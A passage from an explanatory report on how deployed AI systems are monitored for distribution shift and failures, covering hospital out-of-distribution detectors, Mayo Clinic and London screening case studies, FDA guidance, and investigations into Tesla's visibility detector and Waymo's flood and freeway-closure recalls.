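For emergency admissions, the AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74, and the uncertainty scores identified these patients barely better than guessing, so doctors would have received worse predictions with no warning. Ulmer and colleagues expect a hospital would notice such a decline only after treating several of these patients.

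When they trained a model on one collection and showed it patients from the other, an autoencoder and a simpler statistical model of the inputs did best at recognizing the new patients, because the two collections hardly overlapped. But the mortality models worked about as well on the new collection as on the old. So the detectors most easily caught a shift that did little harm and almost entirely missed the harmful one.

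Most of the models also became more confident when the researchers corrupted a measurement. They multiplied one value by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and the uncertainty scores got worse at finding the altered records as the error grew. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes a patient's risk of death from heart rate alone:

risk = 1 / [1 + exp(3 − 0.02 × heart rate)]

The model predicts a risk of 27% at a heart rate of 100 beats a minute, but more than 99.99% if somebody types 1,000 by mistake. Its predicted risk rises the further a value lies on the dangerous side of the boundary it has learned, even when the value is impossible. A rule that rejects impossible heart rates would catch this error.

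Three years later, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) published a larger comparison, *Unmasking the Chameleons*. They tested 7 detectors that model the inputs directly and 17 that reuse a trained classifier, each of the 17 on three kinds of network. They used newer versions of the same two collections, with 18,180 patients from the Boston collection and 54,826 from the multi-hospital one. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector in each test, and of the largest-probability baseline on the simplest network.

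| Normal patients | OOD patients | Best detector | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hospital collection | Boston collection | 1.000 | 0.512 |
| Boston collection | Multi-hospital collection | 0.998 | 0.134 |
| Admitted first to the cardiac unit (Boston) | Admitted first to other units | 0.797 | 0.660 |
| White (multi-hospital) | Other ethnic groups | 0.611 | 0.471 |
| Over 70 (Boston) | 70 or younger | 0.570 | 0.524 |
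| Over 70 (multi-hospital) | 70 or younger | 0.517 | 0.463 |

As with the image benchmarks, the best detector changed from row to row. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the detectors do badly in the lower rows partly because the groups overlap so much. A patient of 69 may look just like one of 71, so a low score there does not necessarily mean the detector is faulty. A hospital that cares about age can separate the two groups perfectly by checking dates of birth.

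The figure of 0.134 is another example of misplaced confidence. A transformer, a newer type of network, raised the figure to 0.661 but did not fully solve the problem.

### Do predictions get worse for unusual patients?

A detector that can't tell one hospital's patients from another's can still be useful if the model makes more errors on the patients the detector flags. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, using data on 10,693 patients from five hospitals in the Dutch national heart registry. The patients had all received a new aortic valve through a catheter, and 3.3% died within 30 days of the procedure. The researchers trained a simple model on four of the hospitals and tested it on the fifth, and did this five times. An autoencoder trained on patients from the same four hospitals scored how unusual each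 patient from the fifth was.

At all five hospitals, prediction error was much higher for patients the autoencoder flagged as OOD. At one hospital, the error rose slowly as patients became less typical, then jumped for the most unusual tenth of patients. The researchers suggest that a hospital could use such a prediction model if a detector flagged OOD patients and withheld their predictions. This is practical where few patients are OOD, as at two of the hospitals. At the other three, the OOD group was large, and the researchers recommend adapting the model instead.

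This is better evidence for per-input detectors than most benchmarks offer, because the patients were real and the study measured errors. But it measured them with the Brier score, which tends to rise when deaths are more common, even if the predicted risks are accurate. An accurate prediction of a 3% risk has an expected score of 0.029 (0.03 × 0.97), while an accurate prediction of an 8% risk has an expected score of 0.074 (0.08 × 0.92). The unusual patients may have been sicker, which would explain part of the difference. There were also few deaths. The hospital with the sudden jump had about 78 in all, so a few more or fewer could change the result for one tenth of its patients a good deal.

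A detector would not have solved the problem at one hospital. The researchers corrected for the difference in patient mix by giving more weight to its patients who resembled those at the other four hospitals, but the predictions there were still worse than expected. They list overfitting and concept drift as possible causes of such a gap.

The doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) also reports worse predictions for OOD patients in two other uses, predicting falls and comparing the quality of intensive care units. In the second use, errors could affect a unit's reputation as well as a patient's care. If the model underestimates the risk of unusual patients, a unit that treats many of them will seem to have too many deaths.

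### A second opinion on brain scans

Hospitals often can't inspect the features or logits inside the AI products they buy, which rules out many detectors. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, avoided this problem at Stanford by comparing the answers of an FDA-cleared commercial bleed detector with those of five networks of their own. They trained the five to find bleeding in head CT scans, using up to 18,370 labelled scans. The more of the five that agree with the product, the more a radiologist can trust its answer on that scan. Like the monitor for missed pedestrians, this one looks for errors rather than unfamiliar inputs.

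On 2,919 stored scans, the results were as follows.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If radiologists rechecked every scan on which at least one network disagreed with the product, they would review 1,302 scans (45%) and could find 77% of the product's errors. About two thirds of these alarms would be false. The 138 errors on which no network disagreed are more dangerous, because the monitor would show the radiologist higher confidence in a wrong answer. These scans mostly showed very faint bleeding or something that looked like blood.

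Fang and colleagues used stricter rules for an alarm. The monitor raised one if no more than two networks agreed with the product's report of a bleed, or if none agreed with its report of no bleed. They chose these rules after seeing how often the product was right at each level of agreement, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The next table gives the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists correct every flagged error, with the false alarm percentage after the slash. The three rates of bleeding are close to those among Stanford's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients.

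| Scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

The monitor looks worthwhile at every rate when the product reports a bleed. When the product reports no bleed, Fang and colleagues see a net benefit only at 30%, because the product is already right so often at lower rates that the monitor can add little.

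That judgement seems too strict, since it counts a false alarm as equal to a missed bleed. Among outpatients, the product's "no bleed" answers are about 98% accurate, so a relative gain of 0.41% means catching about 4 missed bleeds in every 1,000 such answers. There are between three and four false alarms for each bleed caught. Many hospitals would accept that, at least if a second look takes only a minute or two.

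The approach needs a separate set of networks, and labelled scans to train them, for each new task, such as finding a different condition. One set can check several products that do the same task, and the researchers also used theirs on an open-source bleed detector. The benefit from extra training data levelled off at around 10,000 scans. Fang and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could chart agreement over time to test for drift. This would not require true outcomes, but it would miss any shift that caused the same errors in the product and the five networks.

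### Would anyone have acted?

The gains in the last table assume that a radiologist who receives an alarm looks again and gets the right answer, but no radiologist took a second look in the study. Some of the bleeds that the product and all five networks missed were faint, which raises doubts about whether a hurried second look would find the other missed bleeds. Radiologists might also start to ignore the alarms, or become less careful when all five networks agree.

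Responding to a drift test is harder still, because an alarm doesn't identify a patient or a cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) says that after an alarm a hospital should find the root cause and decide whether to correct anything, which takes close collaboration between the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. In Kore and colleagues' study, the alarm was a p-value below 5%, which could not have shown whether the cause was the scanners, the patients or a new disease. The researchers note that no trustworthy automated method exists for finding the cause, and they call for hospitals to have guidance on what to do after an alarm.

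European law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. Under the plan Koch and colleagues describe, an alarm would lead the manufacturer to investigate the cause, then assess whether the product's benefits still outweigh its risks, and make a correction only if needed. They recommend first working with the manufacturer of a deployed product to try the tests on past shifts that the product encountered. This would replace simulated shifts with real ones and could show whether the alarm would have come before the first complaint from a clinic. It would still not test how the manufacturer decides whether to warn customers when it has an alarm but no labels, and the product is in daily use.

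## What has caught shifts in hospitals that use AI today?

Hospitals and developers that have published accounts of monitoring AI mostly found problems by counting things, such as how often the software ran or how many patients it flagged. None of the problems described below were found by a detector that scored how unfamiliar an image or patient record was.

### Runs that fell to zero

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that its radiology staff developed. The algorithms do jobs such as outlining organs and cleaning up noisy images, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Since spring 2024, staff have received a weekly email listing how often each algorithm ran, and they plot the counts on control charts.

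The count dropped to zero for two algorithms. One maps nerve fibres in the brain. Mayo's routing software reads the text labels on each set of images to decide which algorithm should process it, and somebody had changed the label on these scans. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team corrected the routing rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, and changes to the technical systems had cut it off. Mayo retired it because an alternative model was already in use elsewhere.

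A weekly email should reveal such a fault within about a week, though Cook and colleagues don't give dates or say how long the repairs took. Before 2024, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for the results before finishing a report.

The brain scans may have been ordinary, and a per-input detector placed alongside the algorithm would have raised no alarm because it would have received no images. The run count worked because each of these algorithms normally runs about 30 times a week. Another of Mayo's algorithms runs only about three times a week. If its scans arrive at random, about 5% of weeks will have none, so a week without runs is weak evidence of a problem. A normal count also doesn't show that the results are right.

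A similar chart revealed a user's mistake. One week, radiologists' interactions with a body-composition algorithm rose far above the usual level. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm had also been responding to the body-composition results, which could have put unwanted measurements into patients' records. The team explained the difference to the user and revised its training material.

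### New scanners, explained a year later

Mayo took much longer to understand a third fault. One algorithm outlines the arteries of the head and neck, and image specialists then correct the outline. Through much of 2024, the algorithm failed to produce any outline for a growing share of scans. The specialists often reported the failures, but each case looked different and nobody could see a pattern. The running average of the failure rate also stayed below 5%, which made the rise easier to overlook.

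During the algorithm's annual review, the team compared the failed scans with the successful ones. Many of the failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce more detailed images than the scanners that supplied the training data. Some scans from the new machines worked, but the failures came mainly from large images and thin slices, so the team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm. It also developed a new model for the new scanners.

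The specialists' median time was 19 minutes when they had an outline to correct and 44 minutes when they didn't. The software often ran for more than an hour on the large images before it failed, so the specialists could have finished the job by hand in less time.

Mayo's monitoring includes an alert for new scanner models. Cook and colleagues don't report whether the alert went off for these scanners or was added after they arrived. Even a prompt alert would only have shown that the machines were new. Staff still had to compare many failures to learn which scans to exclude.

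That comparison also depended on months of stored records. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a British monitoring platform on stored X-rays and lost part of one site's monitoring data because the platform kept it for only 30 days. If Mayo had kept its records for only 30 days, its annual review could not have traced a fault that built up through the year.

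### Too many recalls in London

Google's breast-screening software had a fault that was easier to see. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on its silent deployment at two London screening services from November 2023 to February 2024. The software gives each mammogram a score and recommends recalling the woman if the score passes a threshold. The researchers had set a threshold for each service using data from around 2016.

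They planned a check after about two weeks, when they would not yet know which women had cancer, so they compared the AI's recall rate with the first human reader's. Their target was a gap of no more than 2 percentage points.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, at the two-week check | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
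| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers raised the threshold at both services. The gap fell to the 2-point limit at the first service but was still 5.3 points at the second.

A sudden increase in cancer could not explain the gap, because the human readers examined the same women's mammograms and recalled far fewer of the women. Counting recalls seems to be a good way to catch this kind of problem, as in the mammography case that Rotalinti and colleagues reported.

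Measuring the AUROC would not have revealed the problem. The software's AUROC was 0.98 both on the older images and in London, because it still ranked suspicious mammograms above normal ones and only the threshold was wrong. There were also few cancers to measure with. Human readers found 73 in the deployment's 9,266 cases, probably fewer than 30 of them before the reset.

Kelly and colleagues think several changes since 2016 contributed, including newer mammography machines, a different mix of patients and human readers who had become more selective. On the stored images, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged with a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% for an older one. So someone with a list of the machines in use at the two services might have predicted part of the problem before the software was switched on.

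Because the deployment was silent, the error affected no patients. In live use, many of the extra recalls would have gone to a panel of readers for a decision, so the first effect would have been more work for the panel. The test doesn't show that recall rates can reveal small shifts, because the rates varied considerably from week to week and the deployment lasted only about two months. Checking that the software worked equally well for a particular group of women would be even harder. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring what share of cancers the software finds in that group, to within 5 percentage points, would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations from the group.

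### Long periods with no fault to find

Therapixel, a French company, monitored its own breast-screening software at four American centres. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, collected 36,581 records between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scores each suspicious area from 1 to 10. For each centre, they counted how often each score *i* occurred, *p*ᵢ, and compared the ten counts with those from an earlier reference set, *q*ᵢ, using the ordinary correlation coefficient:

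*r* = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) / √[Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² × Σ(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)²]

Here *p̄* and *q̄* are the averages of the ten counts. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns have the same shape. Aguilar and colleagues propose investigating any correlation below 0.95. The overall correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, and they concluded that the software had behaved as expected.

This can't show that the method detects real faults, because no fault is known to have occurred. The conclusion also doesn't account for one centre's worst month, when the correlation was 0.923. That is a deviation by the company's own rule, but the paper describes no investigation. Aguilar and colleagues did test one deliberate mismatch by comparing each centre's scores with reference scores for the wrong make of mammography machine. The correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.83, so the rule would catch an error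 that large. A standard significance test flagged only two of the four mismatches.

The rule could miss a dangerous change, because high scores are usually rare and have little effect on the correlation. Suppose the scores from 1 to 10 normally account for 40%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of all scores, and a fault turns every score of 8 or more into a 1. The software no longer reports anything as highly suspicious, yet the correlation is still 0.997. Aguilar and colleagues also calculate how far the scores have moved, which would help staff judge how serious a change is, but their rule for identifying a deviation uses only the correlation.

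A hospital in Amsterdam was able to track true outcomes instead. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues had built a model that predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, to help doctors avoid unnecessary tests. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023) describes how they ran it for a year from October 2021, on 3,035 emergency visits, without showing doctors its predictions. The laboratory tests every culture anyway, so tracking true outcomes required no extra tests.

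The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside the limits of its control chart, perhaps because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing. Despite this shift, the model's AUROC averaged 0.78 and stayed within its limits, as did the two other performance measures, so the researchers did not change the model.

The check was not very sensitive, though. With about 250 visits a month and 13% of cultures positive, the monthly AUROC would vary by about 0.05 by chance alone. On a chart with the usual limits of three standard deviations, the AUROC would have to fall below roughly 0.63 in a single month to raise an alarm. The measured values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

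### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was trained on high-quality retinal photographs, so it had a built-in check designed to reject any image below a set quality. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system.

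The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Under the original protocol, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs.

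In a narrow sense the check worked, because the rejected images were worse than the ones the system had learned from. The automatic referral caused the problems. The researchers discovered this by visiting the clinics regularly over eight months and talking to the nurses. They then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), written by the lead researcher, reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but gives no figures. The nurses' impressions can't settle whether the quality threshold was too strict, since that depends on how many of the rejected images came from eyes with disease.

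A screening system can be accurate and still refer many patients. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, the software detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, for reasons that included disease, poor vision, and ungradable images.

### Comparing the software with doctors' conclusions

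One of the most widely used hospital models is a sepsis warning model that Epic, an American health-records company, supplied to hundreds of hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside audit that compared the model's scores with what had happened to their own hospital's patients in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. The audit could not establish whether a shift had made the model worse or whether it had always been weak at that hospital. After the period the audit covered, staff did notice a shift from the number of alerts. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had set off too many.

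Audits like this take a lot of work, so some researchers now use language models to read radiologists' reports and compare them with the AI's results. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied this method to a commercial bleed detector's results on 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American practices. Radiologists reviewed 200 cases to test the method and found that ChatGPT had misread one report.

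The review also found that, after adjusting for other factors, the odds that a bleed reported by the detector was false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others. A practice can use such a finding to decide which scanners to investigate, though this estimate is uncertain because it comes from a small sample.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found weaker results when it tested nine language models on reports from 14 hospitals. The best had an AUROC of only 0.78 for recognizing whether a report described a bleed. The test was deliberately hard, since most of the reports that the researchers checked by hand disagreed with the bleed detector. About 14% of the hand-checked reports were too vague even for the human reviewers, for example because they recorded only that nothing had changed.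 The language models also often mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they can't recover information that a report leaves out.

A hospital also has to keep its method of checking constant. Flanders and colleagues measured how well the bleed detector agreed with the reports, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.52 when one language model read the reports and 0.57 when all nine voted. A hospital that switched from one model to nine might think its bleed detector had improved.

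Radiologists' reports are an imperfect standard for checking the detector. In Flanders and colleagues' study, the radiologists could see the detector's answer before writing their reports. If a radiologist accepts a wrong answer, the comparison counts it as correct, so monitoring is least likely to reveal errors that misled the radiologist.

Full automation would remove the comparison. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which British rules currently prohibit. They suggest that radiologists could still read a random sample of those X-rays. The sample would have to be large to reveal a change in the error rate. If 1 in 200 X-rays that the software labelled normal were abnormal, a monthly sample of 100 would contain no errors in about 61% of months.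 If the error rate doubled, it would still contain none in about 37% of months.

### How radiologists monitor

Mayo's arrangements are probably unusual. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method was to compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiology reports by hand. Only one radiologist described using software to read the reports.

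The researchers sought radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so radiologists in general may do even less. In a 2022 survey they cite, 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

The interviewees most often blamed a lack of time and staff. Some hospitals had added a button for radiologists to agree or disagree with the AI, but few people used it consistently. One interviewee pointed out that people tend to click when the AI is wrong. The share of clicks that report an error therefore can't serve as an error rate. One radiologist said that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

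### What regulators ask for

The FDA recommends monitoring but has not settled the details. In its draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency says manufacturers should generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance after a device is on sale. MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that the agency still intended to issue a final version. The FDA has put that document on its "B-list" of lower-priority planned guidance. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was again among the topics for the 2027 fiscal year.

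The FDA is also still asking basic questions. It has invited comments on what should trigger closer monitoring and how companies should respond, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, it also asked for views on monitoring them after sale (FDA, 2026).

American rules are clearer about corrections. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and that changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. If the plan specified the method, it might allow a company to reset a threshold quickly, as the researchers did in London.

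The FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Hospitals that use such tools will have to rely more on their own checks. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that regulators have lacked a central way to track how the more than 1,600 FDA-authorized AI devices perform in use, and that the agency has now commissioned one.

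Hospitals get little practical guidance either. Chow and colleagues found that published standards seldom explain how a radiology department should monitor its AI. When they wrote, Britain's voluntary register of radiology AI recorded where hospitals used the software but not how well it performed. International radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring and recommend re-evaluating each system at least once a year. A hospital that checked only once a year could have missed the London recall problem for months, and Mayo's experience with its new scanners shows how long a fault can persist when staff need an annual review to explain it.

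## Do automated vehicles recognise conditions they cannot handle?

Mayo Clinic could take months to find out why its software failed on new scanners, because specialists did the work by hand in the meantime. But a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers 31 metres every second, so it can't collect a batch of 500 cases before deciding that something has changed. It also needs a safe way to respond. US federal safety files on Tesla and Waymo describe several occasions when detection or response went wrong on public roads.

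### Staying inside the design domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that also sets out the levels of driving automation. The domain can specify roads, weather, speeds, places and times of day.

A company can keep its cars within the conditions they were designed for by deciding in advance where and when they may drive, such as by taking a road off the map or calling cars in before a storm. This works only for conditions that somebody can foresee, so the car itself also needs some way to detect when conditions have become too difficult, for example because of a burst water main or sudden fog.

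If there is a driver, the car can warn them and hand over control. This works only if the driver is paying attention and the warning comes early enough. A driverless car can instead request remote assistance. At Waymo, a person in a control centre looks at what the car's cameras show and answers its query or suggests a route, while the car remains in control of the driving. The third option is to stop, preferably off the road. Stopping is often safest on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

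### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes by itself, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to warn the driver when camera visibility is poor. This system resembles a per-input detector, except that it checks for poor visibility rather than for unfamiliar scenes in general.

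This is the clearest case of a deployed detector under official review. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defines the suspected defect as the detector failing to notice poor visibility and warn the driver. It opened an evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026 it began an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that covers about 3.2 million cars.

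The opening document for that stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants like dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The document doesn't give separate counts for these two failures. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

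The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA about seven months later and began developing an update to the detector the day after the report. Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is a weaker claim than preventing them, since a slightly earlier alert could count as an effect. The analysis was also a kind of replay study, done by the company that designed the update. Even so, Tesla doesn't suggest that the update would have made a difference in the other six crashes.

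NHTSA is concerned that the updated detector also fails to give proper warning. In March, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not say how many cars on the road were any better protected. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

We can't tell from nine crashes how often the detector fails. The count is probably too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying relevant crashes. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the detector worked, because a driver who gets a timely warning and takes over leaves no crash report, the same selection effect that hides near misses in hospitals.

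### What NHTSA wants to know

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). They cover much of what an outsider would need to judge any detector. The agency asked how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" versions each produced, and at what threshold. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained, and how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to alert the driver and to disengage.

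In another request, NHTSA asks whether the changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility affected how many real problems the system missed. Raising the detector's threshold would normally cause more misses, but Tesla could also have improved the detector, for example with better training data. It isn't clear from the request which Tesla did.

In 2024 a Tesla update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message, even if the detector works well. There may be a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

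Drivers' beliefs about the system also affect how they respond. The letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, pointed out that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and asked how it reconciled this with its public statements. According to the July letter, reports of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD was having difficulty or that they had to intervene.

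Tesla's formal position is that the driver remains responsible. On an April 2025 earnings call, it also said that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the problem glare causes for its cameras. If that is true, the detector would have less to detect, at least in bright sunlight. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. It has also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. The document's contents aren't public.

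Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgraded investigation, according to TTNews. In August NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those for crash data, details of the alerts and the changes meant to reduce false braking, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step of an investigation. The analysis could lead to a recall, but NHTSA has not announced a conclusion.

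### A flooded road

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on faster roads.

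This car detected the flooding but responded to it wrongly, so a better flood detector might not have helped.

The report doesn't explain why the software chose to continue. One possibility is that it weighed an uncertain flood against the danger of stopping in traffic. Suppose the car thinks the water is too deep with probability *p*. If driving into deep water does harm *F*, and stopping does harm *S* whether or not the water is deep, the car should stop when:

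*p* × *F* > *S*

If driving into a flood is 20 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever *p*, the probability that the road ahead is flooded, is above 5%. Stopping is more dangerous on a fast road. If driving into a flood is only four times as harmful as stopping there, the car should continue until *p* reaches 25%. Software that overestimated the danger of stopping, or underestimated the danger of water, would drive into floods that it had correctly detected. Slowing down doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

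The same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain (its "approved scope of operation"), using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This immediate response did not require the cars to recognise floodwater. It should work when heavy rain is forecast, but not when a pipe bursts on a dry day. Three weeks later Waymo was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

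### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. During 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. The table combines the first recall report, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with the later recall documents as described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
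|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handle closures |
| 18 May | 7 cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | |
| 9 November | 3 | California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo issued another recall |

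The recall report says that cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones. The roadworks had been planned, so a map with up-to-date closures could have kept the cars out even if they could not read the signs.

The explanation is less clear for the Bay Area, where seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Some of the cars may have detected the roadworks and entered anyway, but Waymo's report doesn't give a number. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, who said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. That suggests the car had difficulty with the scene, though a passenger can't tell what the software had recognised.

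The June remedy dealt with both possibilities. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered a construction zone. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and all had the new software by 29 June.

The incidents in October and November show that the remedy was not enough. It may still have had some effect, but judging that would require knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways and how many closures they passed, and the recall reports give neither figure. The incident counts alone give little sign of improvement, with thirteen earlier incidents in about six weeks and eleven later ones in about the same time.

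California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to ban its driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing their repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV pointed to three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates these entries to 5 November, while the recall documents list three incidents on 9 November.

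The DMV also cited a car that tried to get past Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The public accounts don't show whether the software failed to recognise the police manoeuvre, or recognised it and still treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company said nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incidents and that it would keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says the cars may "inadvertently enter", as quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.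 That wording suggests the cars fail to notice the closures, but doesn't rule out the wrong priorities found in May. For now the remedy is to keep cars off freeways, much like Waymo's first response to the flood.

The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. The cars may have recognised an officer but misread a gesture, or they may have stopped for another reason and never recognised the officer. The public accounts don't show which happened here either. Waymo had already installed a software fix when it filed the recall.

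### School buses

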